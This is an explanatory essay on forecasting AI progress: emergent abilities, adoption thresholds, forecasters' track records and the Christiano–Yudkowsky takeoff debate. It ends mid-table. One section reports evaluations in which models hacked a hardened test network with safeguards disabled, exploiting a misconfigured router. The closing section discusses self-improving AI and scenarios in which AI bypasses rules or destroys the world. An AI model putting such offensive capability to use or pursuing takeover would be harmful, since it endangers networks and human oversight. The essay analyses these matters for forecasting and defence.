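Researchers argued about such cases under the name "emergent abilities". In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems, such as adding three-digit numbers, while versions with 13 billion or more did much better. Wei and colleagues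 listed many other tasks with the same pattern. They also warned that all-or-nothing scoring might hide gradual improvement, but they didn't think this explained every case.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo thought scoring methods explained most of the apparent jumps in ability. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), they took outputs from GPT-3 models on arithmetic problems and changed only the scoring. When they counted how many characters would have to change to make each answer correct, the jumps turned into smooth curves. They also generated more test questions, which showed that the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, one that required an exact match and one that gave credit only if the model ranked the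 right option first. The researchers also made image-processing networks appear to gain sudden abilities by choosing strict enough scoring rules.

Wei replied in a blog post that partial credit isn't very helpful for tasks like addition, where people want the right answer. That's a fair point about customers, who need the whole sum to be right and will experience a jump. But the digit-by-digit score is still useful to forecasters who want to know whether anything improved before the jump.

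Some jumps remain even when researchers change the scoring method. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared language models by their pretraining loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and it usually falls smoothly as developers use more computing power. Models with the same loss did about equally well on other tasks, even if they differed in size. On several harder tests, including a broad exam called MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below about 2.2, and then they improved. For the multiple-choice exams, the same threshold appeared when Du and colleagues used continuous scores, such as the probability that a model gave to the correct option.

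Chance in training may explain part of this. In *Distributional Scaling for Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained many small models that differed only in their random starting numbers. On some artificial tasks, a model usually either learned a general method or didn't, with few cases in between. The probability of learning it rose smoothly with model size, but a researcher who trained only one model of each size could see a sudden jump. Developers of frontier models are in this position, since they can't afford to train the same huge model many times.

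Researchers still disagree about how many jumps would remain under the best possible scoring. For any task where improvement looks abrupt, someone may later find a measure that rose gradually beforehand. But a measure found afterwards gives no advance warning, and it's easier to pick one that looks smooth once the results are known. Loss thresholds have a similar weakness. Developers can predict a future model's loss quite well, but they learn which level matters for a task, such as 2.2, only after some models have passed it. It's also unclear how much of this applies to current models, because the experiments were mostly about pretraining, not training by reward.

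### When a tool becomes worth paying for

A customer's decision can have a threshold even when the work and the test don't. A firm will switch to AI when the whole cost of using it, including the cost of checking its work, falls below the cost of the alternative. (How quickly real firms act on this is a separate matter.)

Take a company that pays a clerk $20 to process a complicated invoice. An AI model can do it for $1, but the clerk has to check the result, which costs $12. If the check finds a mistake, undoing the damage and processing the invoice again costs $40. With reliability *p*, the expected cost is

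1 + 12 + (1 − *p*) × 40

At 80% reliability, using the model costs $21, compared with $20 for doing the work by hand, so the company doesn't switch. At 95%, the model costs $15, a saving of a quarter. As the model improves from 60% to 80%, the company buys nothing, and anyone judging progress by its spending would think the technology had stalled. Soon afterwards, reliability passes the break-even point of 82.5% and the company starts sending every invoice to the model.

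The price of the model hardly matters in this example, since making it free would lower the break-even reliability only from 82.5% to 80%. Cutting the cost of checking from $12 to $4 would lower it to 62.5%. AI therefore has an advantage in work like programming, where automatic tests can do some of the checking cheaply.

Missed errors raise the threshold. If the clerk overlooks one mistake in ten, and each one that gets through costs $500, the average mistake costs $86. Using the model now costs $30 per invoice at 80% reliability and $17 at 95%, and the break-even point rises to about 92%. A hospital or a bank, with more to lose from an unnoticed mistake, might need 99.9%. Use across the economy would then rise gradually, as the model's reliability reached the threshold for one kind of customer after another. It would rise suddenly only if many customers had similar thresholds.

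### From no completed runs to all of them

AISI's results of 1 December 2026 are harder to explain as steady progress. After models completed The Last Ones, AISI built more difficult networks for them to attack, the hardest of which is Zero Energy. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in every attempt.

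Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike earlier test networks, it had no weakness that AISI had planted for the model to find, and AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), says that the network had gone through a security design review. Each model started on a computer connected to the network but had no login details. It had to recover a scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research systems, and AISI told it nothing beyond that goal, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026).

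GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure fault cut its twelfth short.

Eleven successes in a row don't prove that a model always succeeds. A model with a true success rate of 76% would manage them about 5% of the time, and one with a true success rate of 24% would fail eleven times in a row equally often. If GPT-5.6 Sol had about as many attempts, the results are just about compatible with a rise from 24% to 76%. That is a gain of 2.3 units of log-odds, whereas a rise from 0% to 100% would be infinite. The real gain was probably bigger than 2.3 units, but we can't tell from these runs how much bigger.

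Graded tests give more information about the size of an improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCyber, where models try to find unknown weaknesses in real software and hardware, and on CyScenarioBench, which tests models on whole attacks. OpenAI compared the same two models on ExploitGym, where a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack.

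| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% | 2.3 |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% | 0.9 |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% | 1.1 |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% | 1.4 |
| ExploitGym | 30% | 42% | 0.5 |

GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all of these tests, and much better on some, but none shows a jump from complete failure to a perfect score. Neither model solved any of FrontierCyber's highest-level challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse on the easy tasks than on the hard ones, so the difficulty labels may not match what is difficult for an AI. General ability rose more modestly. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee puts GPT-5.6 Sol at 162 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and GPT-6 Astra at 166, which is about half the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

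Most of the gains in the table are smaller than the minimum of 2.3 that Zero Energy seems to require. This may be because Zero Energy is a single task. A benchmark's average rises gradually because its problems vary in difficulty, so models start to solve them at different times. Success on any one problem can change much faster. On many tasks near its time horizon, GPT-5 either always succeeded or always failed, and a somewhat better model would presumably have always succeeded on some of the tasks GPT-5 always failed. So when a new model goes from 0% to 100% on one task, the underlying gain could well be about the size the graded tests show.

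Zero Energy also required a long chain of successes, so a modest drop in the error rate could have had a large effect. AISI had already recorded very fast progress in this field. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Three months earlier, its estimate had been eight months. Newer models, including Mythos Preview, then exceeded the faster trend.

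Some evidence suggests a more fundamental change. The Astra models formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier test networks. This network had no planted weakness, so a model that only applies known techniques might never get in, however carefully it works, while a model that can do original research might get in nearly every time. That would be a real threshold in ability, like the ones Du and colleagues found in pretraining. But the earlier networks gave models less reason to do original research, so not seeing it there doesn't prove that older models couldn't do it. Thesis9 also notes AISI's warning that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

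The graded tests make a large but fairly ordinary improvement the more likely explanation, though they can't rule out a new kind of skill. Knowing how far GPT-5.6 Sol usually got would help. If it regularly reached the last few obstacles, its zero would mean much the same as Opus 4.6's zero on The Last Ones. If it never got past the first obstacle, the case for a new ability would be stronger.

A pass rate can hide progress as well as exaggerate it. The two Astra models both scored 100%, but the newer one was much faster and cheaper. Zorz reports that the median run time fell from 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra to 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, and the median cost fell from $429 to $168.

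The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI switched off the safeguards that limit the models' help with hacking, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. Automatic security software was running, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them. AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections for technical reasons, and the systems lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search through.

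AISI also misconfigured a router, which let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network. They could then reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Removing steps like this can greatly raise the success rate on tasks of this kind, so nobody knows whether the Astra models could have broken in from outside. If the same error was present in GPT-5.6 Sol's runs, it doesn't explain why that model failed and the others succeeded.

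These doubts about the underlying gain may not matter much to someone defending a network. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre titled its response *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). "Step change" fairly describes the threat if attackers can get such a model, because a network that kept out one model may not keep out the next, even if the improvement between them was smooth. AISI plans to test the two parts of the attack separately in its next version of Zero Energy, starting some runs outside the network and others from a foothold inside it.

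## What makes people notice, and how well forecasters did

Public attention to AI has come in bursts. Three of the biggest followed the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, and the arrival of AI agents for office work in early 2026. (An agent is a model that works through a job in many steps, using tools such as a web browser.) The technology had improved before each burst, sometimes by a lot, but people mostly reacted to easier access, a lower price or a new product.

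### Three bursts of attention

OpenAI released ChatGPT for free on 30 November 2022, and a million people signed up within five days. According to its launch announcement, the company had adapted ChatGPT from a model in its GPT-3.5 series, which finished training early that year. Programmers had been paying to use closely related models for months. Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review in 2023 that ChatGPT wasn't fundamentally more capable than those earlier models.

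Some of the technology was new. OpenAI had trained the model on conversations, so it could handle follow-up questions and was better at working out what people wanted. But for most people, the bigger change was a web page where they could type a question. Until then, they would have needed a developer account and some skill at wording a request.

The public reaction surprised OpenAI's own staff, perhaps partly because they could compare ChatGPT with a better model. GPT-4 had finished training in August, before ChatGPT came out.

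DeepSeek released V3, an open-weight model, on 26 December 2024. Its technical report put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, much less than most people thought such a model would cost. The figure left out staff, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips. Few people outside the field noticed. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. A week later, DeepSeek's app topped Apple's US download chart, and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, lost 17% of its market value. The loss of nearly $600 billion was the largest any company had ever had in one day.

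R1 didn't advance the frontier, since OpenAI had released o1 four months earlier and had already announced o3. But DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for o1, and anyone could use R1 free in the app. OpenAI kept o1 for paying customers and hid most of its reasoning. R1 was therefore the first reasoning model many people had used, and they could read its reasoning as it worked.

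Investors worried that Nvidia would sell fewer chips if good models needed fewer of them. The training cost behind this worry had been public for a month, so the timing of the fall in Nvidia's shares had more to do with the app's popularity than with any new technical result. Dario Amodei argued that week that V3's cost was roughly in line with the existing trend of falling costs. As the head of a competitor, he had a reason to play down V3, but investors seem to have reached a similar view, since Nvidia's shares hit a new high within five months.

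The third burst followed the largest technical gain. Anthropic had offered Claude Code, an agent for programmers, since February 2025. Its models kept improving, and Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, had a time horizon of about five hours, compared with a little over two for GPT-5 in August. Programmers tried it on bigger jobs over the holidays and wrote about the results. On 12 January 2026 Anthropic released Cowork, a similar agent for people who don't program, and on 30 January it added plugins for particular kinds of office work, including legal.

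On 3 February, shares in software and data companies fell sharply. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal information, lost about 16%, and Bloomberg put the total loss across the affected companies at about $285 billion. The plugins were mostly written instructions and connections to other software, and they ran on a model that had been on sale for ten weeks. Two days after the fall, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, with an estimated horizon more than twice as long. Dating the improvement by share prices would have placed it between the releases of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, when the models hadn't changed.

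### Why people miss large gains

Many people judge AI by a model that is well behind the best one. Before GPT-5 came out, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and 7% of paying subscribers used a reasoning model on a given day, according to figures that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted in August 2025. Reasoning models had been on sale for eleven months by then, and they account for most of the faster progress that Epoch AI found in its test for acceleration. Nearly all of ChatGPT's users had therefore seen little of the period's biggest technical change. GPT-5 chose automatically when to reason, and the shares soon rose to 7% of free users and 24% of paying subscribers.

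Even people with the newest model may only ask it questions that the old one could already answer. Someone who uses it to plan a week's meals won't see the improvement that raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to 94%. Greater accuracy on simple questions is also hard to notice. Suppose a person asks 20 simple questions a week, and a new model raises the share of right answers from 97% to 99%. The old model made a mistake about every 12 days, and the new one makes one every five weeks. That is two-thirds fewer errors, but to be sure of it the person would have to spot the mistakes and keep a record of them for months.

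Expert work is even harder for outsiders to judge. A reader who can't follow a proof can't tell a correct one from a subtly wrong one. That reader may have been impressed by AI's wrong proofs in 2023 and won't notice any improvement in the correct ones of 2026.

People also get used to improvements and stop retrying tasks that AI once failed at. Someone who asked a chatbot for help with a tax return in 2023, got nonsense and never tried again still judges chatbots by how they performed three years ago.

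Survey results are consistent with this, though they don't measure it directly. The polling company Ipsos asks adults around the world about AI every year, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares the results. In both 2024 and 2025, 11% of respondents said AI was very likely to replace their job within five years, and 56% said it wasn't likely. The first reasoning models and DeepSeek's sudden fame came between the two surveys, but people may have noticed the new models and still thought their own jobs were safe.

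Americans didn't become much more worried about AI in 2025. The share who named computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem rose from about 0.45% to 0.625% over the year, according to Epoch AI. A group of forecasters who followed AI closely had expected about 2%.

### What the public and experts expect

The best-known comparison of public and expert opinion comes from the Pew Research Center, which surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. The experts lived in the United States, had written papers or given talks for AI conferences in 2023 or 2024, and said their work related to AI. Of the experts, 73% thought AI would have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 23% of the public. For medical care, the figures were 84% and 44%.

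These questions are about whether AI will do good, so they don't show whether the public has noticed what it can do. A person could believe that AI will soon do most office work and therefore expect it to be bad for jobs. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), another comparison of the public with people who work on AI, makes a similar distinction between subjective opinions and concerns that evidence can settle, such as AI's effect on employment.

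The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) comes closer, because it asks for forecasts that people can check later. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the panel, regularly questioning more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public over three years. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events, mostly in politics and economics. Stanford HAI compared the panel's forecasts and found that the public agreed with the experts on only 9% of those about capabilities. Where they differed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time and faster progress the other 29%.

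The expert panel's own report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), gives the experts' median forecast as generative AI assisting 18% of US work hours by 2030, about four times the level at the time. Stanford HAI reports the experts' forecast as 80%, which is probably wrong, and the public's as 10%. Using the panel's figure, experts expected nearly twice as much use as the public did, rather than eight times as much.

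### How experts did before 2025

Experts have also predicted slower progress than occurred, and some of their mistakes were about what AI could already do. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander reviewed two surveys by the researcher Katja Grace, which asked authors at leading AI conferences when AI would reach 32 milestones. The 352 people who answered in 2016 did well. Of the milestones that Alexander could grade by 2023, they had predicted six too early and six too late.

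Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022. This time nine milestones came earlier than the median answer and none came later. For eight of the nine, the researchers surveyed had thought there was less than a 10% chance of reaching it so soon. ChatGPT reached five of them about three months after the survey closed, though the researchers had expected those five to take between four and ten years. They also predicted that AI would be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although a program had already beaten a former champion in 2019.

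Alexander suspects that many respondents picked a number of years that sounded reasonable for a problem of that difficulty, whatever the date. People who always say a medium-sized problem will take about six years will seem accurate if asked six years before it is solved, but far off if asked six months before. There is suggestive evidence for this in the two surveys, which were six years apart, because the typical predicted date moved three years later between them.

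People who forecast professionally or as a serious hobby did no better on AI. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, organised a contest in which superforecasters predicted scores on two benchmarks a year ahead. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, they expected the best model to score about 13% on MATH, a set of problems from school competitions, but it scored 50%. Steinhardt had expected an even lower score. His 2022 forecasts for the following year were better, with both results near the middle of the range he gave.

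A larger tournament in 2022 brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on global risks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers scored the forecasts on the first 38 questions to come due, four of which were about AI.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
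| Score reached on MMLU, a broad exam | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The forecasters underestimated AI, but they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air by 2024 than the machines actually did, and they expected clean hydrogen to be much cheaper than it was.

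Over all 38 questions, individual forecasters did not beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. The algorithm might not do as well on AI, since many of the questions were about rare events or things that change slowly. But given this result, a forecaster's surprise is a poor guide to whether a trend has broken.

### The forecasts for 2025

Forecasters did much better on 2025. At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked its readers to predict the next year's benchmark scores and some of AI's effects on the world. Epoch AI reviewed the answers from 421 people, most recruited through social media and a newsletter. They were early in their careers, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They were a very unusual group, but well suited to testing whether people who paid close attention could predict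 the gains.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is an expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

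The median forecast was nearly exact on two benchmarks, somewhat too high on one and too low on two. The OSWorld forecast looked more accurate until Epoch corrected the result from 66.3% to 72.6%. Some respondents thought companies would avoid publishing high Cybench scores to avoid drawing attention to their models' hacking ability.

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) notes that the survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and OpenAI announced o3 during that period. Anyone who answered in January knew that a model had already scored 24% on FrontierMath, so a forecast of 40% took less foresight than it appears to in the table.

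Outside the benchmarks, the forecasters' record was mixed. They overestimated how much the public would worry about AI and underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but even tripling the actual figure of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

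Respondents who expected machines to outdo people at everything by 2030 predicted faster benchmark gains than the others, but were about equally accurate overall. A good record of predicting next year's scores is therefore little help in judging whether to believe someone's date for human-level AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-run questions similarly had no correlation with beliefs about existential risk.

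### Todd's scoring of the past 18 months

Benjamin Todd, who joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, reviewed a wider set of predictions, including his own, in October 2026. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, that AI experts had done better but also underestimated it, and that company leaders had been a little too optimistic. According to Todd, someone who heard a leader promise something in six months and assumed it would take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

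| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most panellists: 3 hours by end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most panellists: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
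| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic than most of the panel about both mathematics and programming. His one forecast that may turn out too high is for revenue, with a median of $225 billion for the leading companies combined by the end of 2026. He also agreed with most forecasters that AI wouldn't yet have a large effect on employment or GDP, and he counts that as correct.

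The worst forecasts were about unsolved mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences. By Todd's account, their median date for AI to solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of these seven problems in 2000. According to Todd, AI solved one in September 2026, about 28 years before the median date.

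The survey behind this bad forecast used fairly careful methods. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers wrote to every author they could find from six leading publication venues in 2023, about 20,000 people. They kept the invitation vague and paid people to answer, and 15% did. The 2024 survey was very similar. Each question goes to a random portion of the respondents, so fewer than 1,000 people probably gave a date for this one, but a sample of that size wouldn't produce an error of 28 years.

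A better explanation is that researchers had no method for answering the question. According to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, respondents to the 2023 survey thought such a problem would take AI 27 years, or until 2050. A year later the date had moved to about 2054, even though AI had become much better at mathematics during that year. This is what we would expect from Alexander's explanation if "about 30 years" is what people say when something sounds very hard.

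Other groups were much closer, though still late. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 17 people gave a median of December 2035, with about a one in four chance of it happening before 2030. Their question also required publication in a peer-reviewed journal, which adds time. The median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the LEAP experts put the chance at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less. It is therefore misleading to say that experts in general expected 2054, which was the median of one large survey.

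Todd himself had given only a 7% chance that AI would do it by the end of 2027. He hadn't expected FrontierMath scores to rise so fast, and he had thought solving hard problems with known answers might be quite different from having a new idea.

### Why the forecasts were too slow

Todd blames two errors for most of his misses. One was expecting progress to slow towards its old pace. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often put his forecast about halfway between the old trend and the new one.

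METR's time horizons stood at about an hour in March 2025. At their long-run rate of doubling every seven months, they would reach 8 hours by December 2026, or 38 hours if they doubled every four months. A forecaster who assumed a number of doublings halfway between the two would have predicted about 17 hours. In November 2026, METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours on its newer tasks, already well above that forecast.

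This was not obviously a mistake in reasoning. Dean and Lifland recall that at the end of 2024 many people were discussing whether AI had hit a wall. Someone who thinks two trends are equally likely should forecast something between them, and will be wrong whichever trend holds. If Todd made a mistake, it was giving too little weight to the newer data and hardly considering that progress might speed up again.

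His other error was reading scores on a linear scale instead of a logarithmic one. Suppose a benchmark's best score goes from 2% to 10% in a year. Adding another eight points gives a forecast of 18% for the next year, while steady progress in log-odds would give about 38%. This difference matters when scores start low, as they usually do because people build new benchmarks to be hard. Todd says he had corrected both errors by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved after that.

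### Objections to the scoring

Todd wrote in October 2026, after 18 months of fast progress, so hindsight can bias his view of earlier forecasts. Forecasts of slower progress now look naive, but if training by reward had stopped working in the summer of 2025, forecasts of fast progress would look like hype. He partly avoids this problem by using forecasts with dates and numbers, which nobody can reinterpret later. Hindsight is a bigger problem for his informal predictions of March 2025, which he marked himself, judging about three on track and three or four too slow.

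The forecasts are also correlated, because a better model raises scores on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro and lengthens METR's time horizons. Someone who underestimated the models of 2026 would therefore miss on all three, and that one mistake would look like three. Of the five formal forecasts Todd counts for himself, three fell inside his stated range. The other two, both on benchmarks of this kind, predicted far too little progress.

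Grading a different set of predictions can lead to the opposite conclusion. The website AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026, and only the prediction of a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The misses included Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Altman's that agents would join the workforce that year. These are bold claims by famous people, and the site gives no credit for being nearly right. It counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd would call it slightly optimistic.

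Poorly worded questions can cause problems even in a well-run survey. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) criticises a LEAP question that offered three scenarios for 2030. The slowest one already described something close to human-level AI, so respondents who expected much less had no suitable option. The question also asked what percentage of panellists would pick each scenario in 2030, not how likely each scenario was. If 60% of people think it will rain, the chance of rain may still be 20%. The institute revised its report after critics pointed out the second problem.

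These objections weaken Todd's ranking of who forecast best more than his main finding. The 2021 contest, the 2022 survey and the 2022 tournament all produced the same result with different forecasters, questions and judges, and none depended on his choices. The main exception is the forecasts for 2025, which came from people who already expected very fast progress.

Many people underestimated AI, but this doesn't show that its capabilities jumped. In 2022, researchers gave future dates for things that AI had already done, an error that no change in the technology could have caused. Todd's forecasts underestimated progress in 2025, but *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April of that year, overestimated it. The scenario described AI automating its own research and becoming far more capable than people within about three years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, checked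 it against events in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. They found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the pace the scenario described, an estimate they later raised to about 75%.

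## Whether economic effects will give early notice of powerful AI

Few people follow benchmark scores, but almost everyone would notice if the world economy began growing several times faster than usual. In his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, argued that this would happen before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. If he is right, even people who ignore what the laboratories publish would get a warning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects advanced AI to kill everyone by default, thinks the economy could look fairly normal until the end. Their exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), goes through the essay passage by passage and then turns into a long argument.

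### Christiano's argument and his test

Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build than the technology itself, so it usually comes first. Someone should therefore have a very powerful AI before anyone has an incredibly powerful one.

He adds that many people are trying to profit from AI, so somebody will sell a worse version of an AI as soon as it's worth buying. If a company can raise $10 billion to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worth raising $5 billion to train one that could only transform the world, because it would bring in enormous profits during those six months. Since the worse AI would be nearly as useful, its economic effects should be nearly as large. AI would therefore have visibly changed the world before the most powerful AI arrived.

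Christiano made this checkable by predicting that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output has recently grown by 3% or 4% a year, which doubles it in roughly 20 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year. Christiano calls this scenario a slow takeoff, although the world economy has never grown that fast.

History mostly fits the pattern. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* finds that the doubling of world output that ended in 1820 took 223 years, the next took 83 and the one after that took 33. Even during industrialisation, then, the doubling time never fell to less than a third of its previous length in one step. Growth would fail Christiano's test only if the doubling time fell to about a quarter or less. According to AI Impacts, that may have happened around the start of farming, but the evidence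 from that period is thin.

### Precursors that may not matter

Yudkowsky accepts that powerful AI will have precursors, but he doubts they will have much effect. His favourite comparison is a nuclear chain reaction, where nearly identical reactors can produce very different results. If each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average, almost none are left after 10,000 generations, but if each produces 1.001, there are about 22,000 times as many as at the start. Yudkowsky thinks AI that improves itself could cross a similar line, where one system runs out of improvements and a slightly better one never does.

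In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander doubts the comparison between AI progress and a nuclear chain reaction. AI has no equivalent of neutron decay, so any system that can keep improving itself will eventually become powerful. How quickly depends on how long each improvement takes, and the comparison doesn't help estimate that. He also thinks AI can do part of the work of research before it can do all of it, much as junior staff do a lot of the work in laboratories that still need a brilliant professor.

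The two sides also disagree about what chimpanzees imply for AI. A chimp's brain is about a third the size of a human's, but chimps have almost no technology. If AI development went the same way, a near-human AI might be economically worthless shortly before a human-level one changed everything. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimps for their ability to build things, so it could easily leave a large improvement unmade. Alexander compares evolution to a company that has designed brilliant products for years but never set up a sales department. AI companies, Christiano argues, are trying to make AI useful, so they would make a simple change if it made a product ten times better.

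This is a good answer for abilities that companies can measure and sell, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky's underlying point that humans prove such designs exist. A fairly small change to a brain opened up a huge range of abilities, whatever evolution was selecting for. Nobody knows whether current methods of training AI will produce a similar change.

Yudkowsky also objects that progress tends to look smooth only afterwards, once somebody has found the right measure to plot. Alexander illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year. A minor journal publishes a paper about it in the year it goes from 5 to 15, and it transforms society in the year it goes from 66 to 200. A historian could later draw a steady line through both years, but people who didn't know at the time which scores mattered would have had no warning from it.

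The same problem arose with real language models. The GPT models improved steadily at predicting text, but no one could tell from this at which score a model would start writing usable code. Christiano replies that he is happy to predict things people do care about, such as how much customers pay for AI or how many jobs it does, and he expects those to rise gradually too. If Yudkowsky thinks dollars are the wrong measure, Christiano wants him to name a better one in advance.

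### What investors and regulators might miss or block

The argument also depends on people finding and funding the profitable approach early. Yudkowsky thinks they often don't. A year before Bitcoin, nobody had built a cryptocurrency with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. When the Wright brothers flew, people were investing heavily in transport, but little of that money went into machines like theirs. A trillion dollars could go into AI while the decisive system came from a small project that nobody had thought worth funding.

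His main example from AI is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. Christiano thinks it looks like a leap because a large company had moved into a field where individual programmers used to set the records. In a later discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he argued that heavy investment in software as a whole doesn't mean anyone had put much effort into Go. He expects fewer such leaps once companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, because they will already have made the easy improvements. But he says that a rise in research spending from $100 billion to $1 trillion within one year would bring his view closer to Yudkowsky's.

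Regulation may limit what an AI can do even after somebody has built and funded it. In 2021 Yudkowsky observed that researchers could already design a vaccine in a day and spent the rest of the time getting permission to sell it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would hardly help. Better AI translation wouldn't remove barriers to trade or migration, and houses that robots could build cheaply still wouldn't get planning permission. He has said that AI might destroy the world before an ordinary person can buy a self-driving car. In his view, AI would first have a large economic effect when it became capable enough to bypass the rules, which would be too late to give early notice.

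Christiano thinks it unlikely that every country would block every use of AI. Factories, solar panels, mining equipment, semiconductors and everything that goes into a data centre could be much improved, and some governments would allow it. AI also needn't spread to every business to affect economic statistics. Google was already about 1% of the US economy, by his estimate, and a few companies like it could grow to 10% or 20%.

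Yudkowsky's objection seems strongest for medicine, housing and transport, and weakest for software, since nobody needs a licence to write a program with AI. The economic effects of AI could therefore be large in a few industries but hard to see in the economy as a whole.

### A slow takeoff that looks sudden

Christiano's test doesn't guarantee a long warning, as a simple example shows. Suppose AI and people do the same kinds of work, so total output is the sum of what each produces. Human output stays at 100 a year, while AI output starts at 1 and triples every year.

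| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
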